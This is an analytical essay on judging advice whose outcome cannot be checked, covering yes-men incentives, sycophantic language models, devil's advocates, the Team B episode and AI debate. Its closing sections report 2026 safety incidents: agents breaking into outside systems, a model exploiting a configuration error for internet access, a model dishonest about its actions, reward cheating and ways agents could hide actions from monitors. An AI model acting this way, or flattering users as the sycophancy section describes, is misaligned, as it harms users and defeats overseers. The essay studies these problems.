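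Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast’s A Theory of ‘Yes Men’*, argues that markets correct the problem because firms full of yes-men lose money, while governments face little such pressure. That may be true of firms over many decisions, but market pressure helps less with a single merger, whose losses may come years later.

In Prendergast's model, a manager should hide her opinion for as long as possible. Overcoming Bias points out that real bosses usually make their opinions plain, perhaps because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Someone who asks a chatbot "Aren't sanctions the only serious option?" also reveals their opinion before getting any advice.

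### Why a rational evaluator rewards agreement

Prendergast's manager deliberately pays for agreement, but *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows that an evaluator can reward agreement while trying only to identify good advisers. The paper is about news outlets, which slant their reports towards customers' beliefs to gain a reputation for quality.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator is 80% sure that option A is better than option B. A competent adviser identifies the better option 90% of the time and an incompetent one 50% of the time. The evaluator thinks their adviser is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and expects honest advice either way.

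A competent adviser would then recommend A in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of such cases and B in the other 26%. An incompetent one would recommend each half the time. The evaluator's belief that the adviser is competent therefore changes from 50% to

- 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50) = 60% if the adviser recommends A;
- 0.26/(0.26 + 0.50) = 34% if the adviser recommends B.

Suppose a competent adviser started with the same 80% belief in A, but its evidence points to B. It should now be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) = 69% sure that B is better. Its reputation falls to 34% if it recommends B, but rises to 60% if it recommends A against its own judgement.

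The evaluator's choice of A is logical even after the adviser recommends B. Because the adviser may be incompetent, the evaluator should put only a 37% chance on B being the better option. To change the decision, the adviser would first have to show that it is competent, and honestly disagreeing with the evaluator makes that harder. If the adviser instead always recommends A to be safe, an evaluator who believes the adviser is honest becomes 90% sure of A without having learned anything.

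Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less slanting when customers get independent evidence of the truth. If the evaluator here always learned afterwards which option was better, the adviser with evidence for B could expect a reputation of 50% for recommending B and 31% for recommending A. Recommending B gives the adviser a better expected reputation as long as the evaluator learns the answer in more than about 58% of cases. An economist who forecasts inflation easily meets that condition because the figures come out every month, but an adviser on sanctions doesn't because nobody learns how the talks would have gone.

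Advice can lose information even when the truth later comes out. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2005) models an expert who wants to look well informed and whom others judge by both the advice and the eventual facts. In equilibrium, the expert effectively sends at most two messages. An expert whose private estimates range from 5% to 95% might therefore convey only "likely" or "unlikely".

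An adviser who doesn't care about reputation may still favour options that look good to the decision-maker, to get something approved. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that this can happen even when both sides would be better off with another project. For example, a consultant might recommend buying a famous company over a better but obscure one because they expect the board would reject the obscure one and buy nothing.

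### Models trained on approval

This argument applies to a language model even if it has no desire for a good reputation, because training reinforces whatever evaluators score highly. If users reveal their views in their questions, the model can learn to match each user. Otherwise, it can learn the average prior of the people who graded its answers and recommend the same option to everyone. A model used as a judge can also have a prior, so the argument extends to the financial adviser that Intuit's researchers trained on another model's scores.

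Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models side with their users and how people respond. The study, published in *Science*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and others of its generation, on three sets of prompts:

| Prompts | How often the models affirmed the user's action |
|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 48% more than people, who did so 39% of the time |
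| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature | 47% |

Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because it is the average of the three figures in the table, and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design. Reddit users hear only one side of a quarrel, so their verdict isn't always right, but the researchers got similar results with other human judges.

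They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. Afterwards, those who had talked to the supportive model were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

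Participants nonetheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the source more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in the reply but didn't weaken its effect on their judgement. Many described the supportive models as "objective" or "fair".

These ratings are what a developer would collect as a training signal, so the experiments are good evidence that the incentive exists. The researchers didn't train a model on such ratings, so the experiments don't show how much that training would change one. The ratings also don't show whether participants inferred competence from agreement, which is Gentzkow and Shapiro's mechanism, or simply enjoyed hearing that they were right. The researchers compared supportive replies only with critical ones, leaving out neutral replies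 because participants often read them as support.

### Advice that follows fashion

The Esade study of "trendslop", mentioned at the start, is Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the seven dilemmas:

- exploration or exploitation
- centralisation or decentralisation
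- short term or long term
- competition or collaboration
- radical or incremental change
- differentiation or commodification
- automation or augmentation

For both start-ups and conglomerates, the models usually chose to differentiate the company's products instead of competing as a commodity supplier, to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them, and to plan for the long term.

The researchers then tested ChatGPT-5 further in over 15,000 trials. (Rogelberg spreads these trials over all seven models, but the researchers' article attributes them to ChatGPT-5.) They reversed the order of the options, asked for pros and cons, and promised the model a reward for success. On differentiation and augmentation, these changes reduced the share of fashionable answers by less than 2%. On some questions, ChatGPT recommended both strategies instead of choosing one.

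Romasanta and colleagues infer that the advice is poor because it hardly varies with the company's circumstances. They didn't observe how any company fared, so the inference depends on how often the fashionable option is wrong. If differentiation is the better strategy for 85% of the companies described, a model that always recommends it is right more often than an adviser who studies each company carefully and is right 75% of the time. But the model gives the wrong advice to every company in the other 15%, which are the companies that most need an adviser who looks at the details.

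The researchers attribute the preference to the texts that models learn from, in which "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated. Graders who share those associations could reinforce the preference. One could test the researchers' explanation by describing the same strategies without the buzzwords, for example as "sell a standard product at the lowest price", and seeing whether the preference weakens.

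### Human advisers who correct for a client's AI

A human adviser may also slant advice because the client has a chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what the client's AI system will recommend, but not whether the client will ask it. The adviser compensates by moving their own recommendation in the opposite direction from the AI's.

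Suppose an analyst wants a client to bid 100 million for a company. The client's own first guess is also 100, but a chatbot would say 130. The client gives the analyst's figure the same weight as that first guess and the chatbot's figure twice as much. In Liu and Sinchaisri's formula, the analyst's best recommendation depends on how likely the client is to consult the chatbot:

| Chance that the client asks the chatbot | Analyst recommends | Client's bid without the chatbot | Client's bid with the chatbot |
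|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | – |
| 50% | 88 | 94 | 112 |
| 100% | 40 | – | 100 |

At 50%, the bid is wrong whether or not the client asks. The analyst's expected loss, measured by the squared error of the bid, is largest when the chance is two-thirds. It is zero at 0% and 100%, when the analyst knows exactly what to correct for.

The model assumes that the client takes the analyst's figure at face value and that the analyst knows how much the client trusts each source. No experiment has yet shown that advisers distort their figures this way, and a recommendation of 40 would surely make most clients suspicious. But if advisers do distort their figures, even slightly, their reports become a poor standard for judging an AI system. An evaluator who compared the analyst's 88 with the chatbot's 130 would overstate their disagreement, because the analyst believes the figure is 100.

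### Tests that need no counterfactual outcome

An evaluator can look for conformity without knowing which option is better, by checking what makes the recommendation change.

The most direct way to detect this is to reverse the user's stated view. An evaluator could give a model the same file 200 times, saying in half the prompts that the cabinet leans towards sanctions and in the other half that it leans towards talks. If the model recommends sanctions 70 times out of 100 in the first case and 40 in the second, the stated view changed about 30 recommendations in 100. A commenter on Overcoming Bias described a cruder version for the office, in which a boss announces a fake opinion and fires everyone who agrees. That would also get rid of people who honestly held the opinion, so the evaluator needs to try both views.

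Some movement towards the evaluator's view is legitimate, however. Suppose the file alone makes it 70% likely that talks are better, and the cabinet's leanings, based on separate information, are right 60% of the time. The model should then give talks a 61% chance of being better if the cabinet leans towards sanctions and a 78% chance if it leans towards talks. Because the recommendation should be the same in both cases, the evaluator should ask for probabilities as well. The evaluator can also attribute the same opinion to an equally well-informed stranger. A model that moves further for its user than for the stranger is probably conforming. A model that recommends talks in every crisis would still pass all these checks.

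To catch that model, the evaluator can keep the cabinet's view fixed and change the decisive fact, which in the earlier example was whether the neighbour's currency reserves would run out within a year. A model that gives the same recommendation whether the reserves in the file would last three months or five years isn't using the evidence. The evaluator should also change facts that don't matter, such as the name of the capital, because a model that changes its recommendation whenever any fact changes isn't using the evidence well.

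Agreeing on which facts are decisive is difficult. An evaluator who thinks sanctions work by draining reserves would fail a model that gives more weight to the neighbour's domestic politics, even if the model were right. The test would then reward agreeing with the evaluator's theory instead of agreeing with their preferred option. The test works best where people who favour different options agree on what would change their minds.

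Evaluators can also hide their opinions from the adviser, as Prendergast's model suggests. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) examines the drawbacks of doing this when a manager's opinion rests on information the worker could use. In its model, a worwho knows what the manager knows can direct the search better and doesn't have to rediscover that information, but may make less effort. Whether the manager should keep quiet therefore depends on how much her information would help. A cabinet can often avoid this dilemma by giving the AI system its intercepted cable without the conclusion the cabinet drew from it.

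Hiding an evaluator's opinion from the model doesn't remove its effect on the score. If most evaluators favour sanctions, training will still reward recommending sanctions on average. A developer can measure this effect by having evaluators record their views first, then comparing the scores that supporters of sanctions and supporters of talks give the same brief. If supporters of sanctions score a brief recommending sanctions 8 out of 10 and supporters of talks score it 6, the 2-point gap comes at least partly from their prior views. Weighting the two groups equally would stop either side's views from dominating, but wouldn't correct a belief they share.

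### When the evaluator has good reason to be confident

Someone could object that this is too hard on evaluators. A diplomat who is 80% sure of an option may base that confidence on decades of experience, and a chatbot that contradicts her is more likely to be mistaken than one that agrees. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's example, the evaluator was right to trust the dissenting adviser less.

The objection is sound as far as the decision goes. A well-informed prior should count, but only once. Suppose the diplomat knows that the adviser is competent. The adviser's evidence favours B by nine to one and the diplomat's prior favours A by four to one, so together they favour B by nine to four, which is the 69% from before. If the adviser reports only "69% for B" and the diplomat mistakes that for fresh evidence, she will apply her prior a second time, arrive at 36% for B and choose A.

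The adviser can prevent this by stating how strongly its own evidence favours each option, separately from its conclusion. A developer can reward that by scoring the adviser on the evidence it reports, and leave the decision-maker to apply the evaluator's prior.

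## Devil's advocates, red teams and competing analyses

An organisation that can't remove its evaluators' bias can still appoint someone to argue against the option they favour. If a cabinet leans towards sanctions, an official or an AI model can look for weaknesses in that plan before anyone carries it out. Four practices have similar names but work differently:

- A *devil's advocate* objects because someone assigned the role. In a variant called *dialectical inquiry*, the critic must also propose a different plan.
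- An *authentic dissenter* objects because she believes the plan is wrong.
- A *red team* plays the opponent, as in a wargame, and tries to defeat the plan.
- In a *competing analysis*, separate teams study the same evidence and reach their own conclusions.

### Experiments with assigned critics

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups that worked on a business case using a devil's advocate, dialectical inquiry or consensus. The first two methods both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their own decisions.

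In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) used new data to compare each group with its own members. Groups that used either kind of criticism did better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. It is unclear which kind works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocates produced the better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 review found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't.

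A business case has no correct answer, so the scores for recommendations and assumptions are opinions about quality. A group that has just answered a critic will probably address more of a rater's objections, whether or not its plan would earn more money. Some early experiments avoided this problem by having people learn to predict a result from several cues, a task with a definite answer. But Schweiger called the comparisons of the two methods on such tasks equivocal, and found signs that the order of presentation affected the results.

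An assigned critic also seems a weak substitute for a sincere one. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the role, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real view nobody knew. Participants discussed a compensation case, and all four critics used the same pre-programmed arguments, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The authentic dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates.

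In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a lone dissenter frees others to disagree with the majority, even when the dissenter is wrong. Dissent can therefore improve a discussion without showing which side is right.

### The Team B exercise

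The best-known competing analysis concerned Soviet nuclear forces. American intelligence agencies regularly produced a joint estimate of these forces, and by 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the estimates understated Soviet progress. The board proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put off the proposal, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it in 1976. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes three outside teams, two on technical questions and a third on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third.

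Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team. Its members and advisers included two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt, and the defence officials Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. The introduction to their report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organisers chose analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The team had twelve weeks at most and acknowledged that its work suffered from haste.

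Team B concluded that the official analysts relied too heavily on satellites and other technical sources, and assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans, an error called *mirror-imaging*. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, but Team B thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win one, and were seeking military superiority. It said the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

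Some of Team B's reasoning made its conclusion hard to refute. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound, but American intelligence had found no such system in service. Team B found this hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. If finding a system and failing to find one both count as evidence of a threat, no observation can count as evidence against it.

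Raymond Garthoff later compared the team's claims with what happened, in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*:

| What Team B expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235 |
| Continued growth of the SS-16 mobile missile programme, and possible conversion of the shorter-range SS-20 to reach America | The Soviet Union deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
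| No restraint on strategic forces from the civilian economy | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending, and did not increase it for nine years |
| Submarine detection without sound, perhaps already in service | The threat did not arise |

Garthoff judged that virtually all of the team's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He had long disputed such alarming views of Soviet plans, so his verdict might not be enough by itself, but Soviet documents support much of it. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used them to show that Soviet missiles were less accurate, and their silos weaker, than American intelligence believed. He found that the missile programme was aimed mainly at surviving an attack and retaliating, and he saw no sign that a first strike was an objective.

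### The dispute over its value

The official analysts had also made large errors. In 1957 they predicted up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the true number was four. From 1963 to 1968 they underestimated how many the Soviet Union would build. An internal review, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge that intelligence consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic", but agreed that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives.

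The Senate committee supported outside review in principle but concluded that the team's membership had predetermined the outcome. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a test of why past estimates had been too low should naturally use people who disagreed with those estimates. He said the equivalent in 1962 would have been a team of people who had doubted the earlier, exaggerated missile counts.

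Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without judging who was right. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) made the same complaint about the press, saying that critics attacked the team's motives and never asked whether its conclusion was true. This is a fair standard, but the later evidence on bombers, missiles and spending went against the team. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) nevertheless maintains that some of the analytical faults Team B identified still affect American assessments.

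### When the choice of challengers is biased

Moynihan's argument assumes that the organisers know which way the current estimate is wrong. Suppose the official estimate is off by *e* and the challengers' estimate is off by *c*. Their average is off by (*e* + *c*)/2, which is a smaller error than *e* only if *c* lies between −3*e* and *e*. Averaging therefore makes the estimate worse when the challengers err in the same direction as the officials, but further.

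This seems to have happened with missile accuracy. Before 1976, American analysts thought that half the warheads from the newest Soviet missiles would land within about 470 metres of their targets. One of the outside teams argued that the missiles were more accurate, and later official estimates generally used about 400 metres. The Soviet figures in Podvig's research are 650 to 700 metres, so the revision increased the official error from about 180 to 230 metres to between 250 and 300. Garthoff attributes such changes to new evidence, not to the outside teams' arguments, but either way the competition didn't correct the error.

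The Senate committee had praised the give-and-take in the technical discussions, so even a constructive exchange can make an estimate less accurate. A more pessimistic team might have helped in 1965, when analysts expected too few Soviet missiles. In 1976 the board would have needed a second team that thought the official estimate too alarming. Nobody knows beforehand which way an estimate needs correcting, so appointing challengers on both sides is safer.

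Fear of Soviet missiles helped justify a large American build-up. Podvig's evidence weakens that justification, but doesn't show how Soviet leaders would have behaved if the United States had built less.

### AI critics and debates between models

AI makes it easy to have every option challenged. A cabinet can tell one model to attack a plan, or give the same file to several models and compare their recommendations. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed *AI Safety via Debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks the winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

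In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models as judges. Debate helped these judges when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

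*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a policy setting, because its judges already had strong views about Covid-19 or climate change. Hearing two models argue opposite sides made them 4% to 10% more accurate than talking to a single model. The gain was smaller for judges sceptical of mainstream science than for those who accepted it.

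All three experiments had known correct answers. Bocconi's experiment with the AI Aristotle is a better guide to strategy because it had none. Managers who used Aristotle became more confident, but experts did not rate their plans any higher. Aristotle helps managers build their case as well as test it, though, so a model that only criticizes might do better.

It is also unclear whether an AI critic counts as an authentic dissenter. A model told to object is a devil's advocate, and users who know this may dismiss its objections. A cabinet could instead ask several models for recommendations without assigning sides, then have those that disagree defend their answers. Nemeth's experiment suggests that people would take such disagreement more seriously, but it tested only human dissenters.

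### Whether two copies can disagree independently

Two copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to overlook the same things. Suppose an AI adviser misses a decisive fact in 30 cases out of 100. If a critic also misses such facts 30% of the time, independently of the adviser, both would miss the fact in 9 cases. If the critic instead misses 80% of the facts that the adviser missed, both would miss the fact in 24 cases. The cabinet would see two models agree and might wrongly become more confident.

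Giving copies of a model different roles may not help much, because assigned personalities did not significantly change models' choices in a simulated Taiwan crisis.

Using models from different companies should help, but only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The questions had known answers, but the "trendslop" in the Esade study suggests a similar problem with strategic advice. Nobody can measure correlated errors directly on strategy, because that requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

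### What winning an argument can establish

Someone who trusts a recommendation because it withstood criticism relies on four premises:

1. The critics find the flaws that matter.
2. They don't share the adviser's errors.
3. The judge responds to the strength of an objection, not to the skill of whoever makes it.
4. The option with the better arguments would also have the better results.

The first premise is often reasonable for omissions and weak assumptions. If a sanctions plan ignores a country that could buy the neighbour's oil, a critic can point this out and the cabinet can check it. The second premise is doubtful for similar models, and was doubtful for Team B.

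The third premise can fail with people as well as with AI. According to the Senate committee, the intelligence agencies sent relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate members of Team B. Khan and colleagues partly answer this concern, since they found that making their debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth. But those debaters could quote from a story that contained the answer, and people debating sanctions have no source that contains the outcome.

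An evaluator can measure the effect of skill by having the debaters swap sides. Suppose 70% of judges choose sanctions when model X argues for them, and 40% do when X argues for talks. X's skill, or the judges' trust in it, then accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points. Averaging the two figures gives 55% for sanctions, which is fairer to both options but still reflects the judges' prior beliefs.

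Debate cannot establish the fourth premise, because both sides can answer every objection and still disagree about whether the neighbour's currency reserves will run out.

Defenders of debate can reply that decision-makers have to choose anyway, and will choose better if they have heard the objections. This is a good reason to hold the debate, but not to treat the winner as correct. They can also reply that debate can produce claims that people can test later. Team B deserves some credit for this, because its forecast of 500 bombers was definite enough to be proved wrong.

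### A procedure for decision-makers

A cabinet choosing between sanctions and talks could proceed as follows:

1. Ministers privately write down which option they favour, how likely each is to work, and what would change their minds.
2. Several AI models from different developers, and at least one human team, read the same file and make sealed recommendations. Nobody tells them what the ministers think.
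3. The cabinet appoints challengers who think the threat is greater than the file suggests and others who think it is smaller. It gives them equal time and matches them in seniority.
4. Each challenger lists the facts the plan omits, the assumptions it depends on, and a dated forecast that would come out differently if the challenger were right.
5. Someone with no stake in the choice checks the factual objections against the file. Any models that debate the remaining ones then swap sides and debate again.
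6. The ministers record which objections changed the plan or their probabilities, without declaring a winner.
7. Officials score the forecasts as results arrive, and use the scores when they next choose advisers and challengers.

Even if every model and team recommends the same option, the cabinet should ask someone to make the best case for the other. An assigned critic is probably less effective than a sincere one, but may still find an omission that ministers can check before they act.

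## Advice on AI governance and safety strategy

Consulting models from several developers matters most when a decision concerns the developers themselves. In 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped some of their training to improve safeguards. If either company or a government had asked an AI system whether to stop the training, the advice would have been unusually hard to evaluate.

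Decisions about AI governance and safety strategy are rare and perhaps irreversible. A pause can't undo the damage once a model has broken into other people's computers, and a developer that pauses may never regain its lead. The AI adviser's developer may also gain or lose from the advice, and a pause could delay the adviser's successors or restrict the adviser's use.

Experts disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and societies make. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a system that follows human intentions could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, so they propose limits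 on how far AI may surpass people. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices far from good enough. A short pause to repair safeguards makes good sense on Amodei's view but may achieve little on thezvi's, and the result of one pause won't show which of them is right.

### What OpenAI decided

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. On 18 August it described its response in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

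- It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well.)
- It was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and to monitor more of what its models did. It reported "great cost and delays" but gave few figures, one of which was that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance.

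OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions.

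### What nobody can know about the alternative

Nobody can check whether the August pause helped, because OpenAI didn't train the same models through August under the old rules. The September incident may show that the pause failed, but without the new monitoring the model might have gone further before anyone noticed.

OpenAI does make one counterfactual claim. Based on retrospective testing, it believes the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Those safeguards are separate from the pause, so the claim doesn't show that pausing helped. If anything, it suggests that leaving the safeguards on during the test would have been an easier option, although the test would then have revealed less about what the models could do.

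OpenAI also reports that Astra behaved better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI credits several long-running research projects for Astra's behaviour, so the pause may have contributed little.

A successful pause can also look like a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks a training run is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A dangerous run has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident within three months, which a pause would cut to 2%. A safe run causes none. If the developer pauses and no incident occurs in those three months, the evaluator's probability that the run was dangerous falls only from 50% to 49.5% (0.98 divided by 1.98). The evaluator has learned almost nothing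 about whether the run was dangerous, even though pausing would prevent eight incidents in every hundred dangerous runs.

Engineers' findings during the pause are more informative. If they find a serious flaw in 80% of dangerous runs and 20% of safe ones, finding one raises the probability that a run is dangerous from 50% to 80%. The flaws OpenAI's agents found before 1 October are evidence of this kind, but OpenAI might have found them without stopping training.

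Anthropic came closer to testing the option it hadn't taken. In the summer, it paused some higher-risk training environments (sets of tasks with a program that scores the model's attempts) for several weeks after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers. In the spring, it had spent about a month repairing environments that models could cheat in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that this work may have prevented more severe incidents.

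Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments known to allow cheating, to see what a model trained without such protections would do. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its isolated system and attack other companies' computers. The same model before that training didn't misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The comparison is good evidence that cheating in training can cause dangerous behaviour. But all 80 environments were faulty, whereas Anthropic had flagged only a little over 10% of its normal mix, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of skipping the repairs. It also doesn't test the summer pause.

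### What each proxy test could contribute

Suppose an AI system had advised OpenAI for or against the August pause. An evaluator could use the proxy tests as follows:

| Proxy test | What it could contribute | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Whether the adviser's earlier forecasts of incidents came true | Whether its few recommendations to pause were right |
| Records of past decisions | How often training jobs set off alarms under different controls | How the jobs OpenAI judged too risky to resume would have gone |
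| Randomised trial | The effect of stricter controls, if a lottery decides which low-risk jobs get them first | The effect of stopping the riskiest jobs |
| Wargame | Ways rivals might respond to a pause | Whether real rivals would respond that way |
| Simulation | How a model behaves when it has a chance to cheat or escape | Whether it behaves the same way in real training |
| Audit of estimates | Whether the delay and computing costs matched the forecast | How much harm the pause prevented |
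| Historical cases | Considerations from earlier pauses, such as the 1974 moratorium on some genetic experiments | What the adviser would have said without knowing how they ended |
| Expert review | Whether the advice overlooked a known fact, such as which runs had no monitoring | Which view of the risk is correct |
| Organised dissent | Specific flaws that engineers can confirm | Whether a model would have exploited them |

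Organised dissent looks most useful here because its findings are easy to check. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. An adviser who had warned about gaps in monitoring would deserve credit. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes.

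Researchers could not feasibly run a trial of pausing itself. Even in the invented example, where a pause cuts the risk from 10% to 2%, they would need about 134 dangerous runs with a pause and 134 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

One developer's pause may also change what the others do. In February, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training when a model's abilities outran its controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead. After OpenAI later scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi urged Anthropic to hold back its own strongest models in return.

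On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of training a new model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's pauses did more good than its own safety records can show if they made Anthropic's delay more likely, but less good than those records suggest if they mainly helped a less careful rival catch up.

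### Exercises and benchmarks on AI strategy

Some groups have used games to explore such reactions. In *Intelligence Rising*, players run governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of these games to describe how races destabilised the simulated world and how players' international agreements proved fragile. The paper reports the facilitators' observations and does not measure how pausing compares with continuing.

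The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), which has two endings. In one, the leading company slows down after finding signs that its AI is deceiving it, and people keep control. In the other, the company keeps racing and AI kills nearly everyone. But the writers decided what each choice would lead to.

An organiser could use such a game to test advice by secretly varying whether the simulated AI is dangerous and giving an AI system's recommendation to a random subset of teams. A system that recommended a pause in every game would do badly in those where the simulated AI was safe and a rival overtook the team. As in any wargame, the results would still depend on how heavily the designers penalised each mistake.

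There appears to be no established benchmark for recommendations on AI policy. Decision theory offers a possible design. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates questions with an agreed answer from questions on which philosophers disagree. Models that did better on the agreed questions also tended to favour one side of the philosophical dispute. This could mean that better reasoners recognise that this side is right, or only that stronger models have similar training. Results from a benchmark on AI strategy would have the same ambiguity. The benchmark could fairly score whether a model understands a safety policy, but not whether the model is right to recommend a pause.

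### Whether a model favours its developer

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots for several manipulative behaviours, including bias towards their developer's products, and found that some models showed this bias. Recommending a chatbot is very different from advising a government on AI, and there seems to be no published test of developer bias in policy advice.

An evaluator could run one by giving two models the same file on a safety incident and changing only the name of the company involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they recommend a pause this often:

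| | File names OpenAI | File names Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 40% | 60% |
| Anthropic's model | 55% | 45% |

OpenAI's model recommends a pause 20 percentage points more often for Anthropic than for OpenAI, while Anthropic's model recommends one 10 points less often for Anthropic than for OpenAI. If the companies' reputations affect both models' recommendations equally, and each model is equally biased toward its own developer, then reputation raises the rate of recommended pauses for Anthropic by 5 points relative to OpenAI, and bias raises the rate for each developer's rival by 15 points relative to the developer. With only one of the models, the evaluator couldn't separate the two effects.

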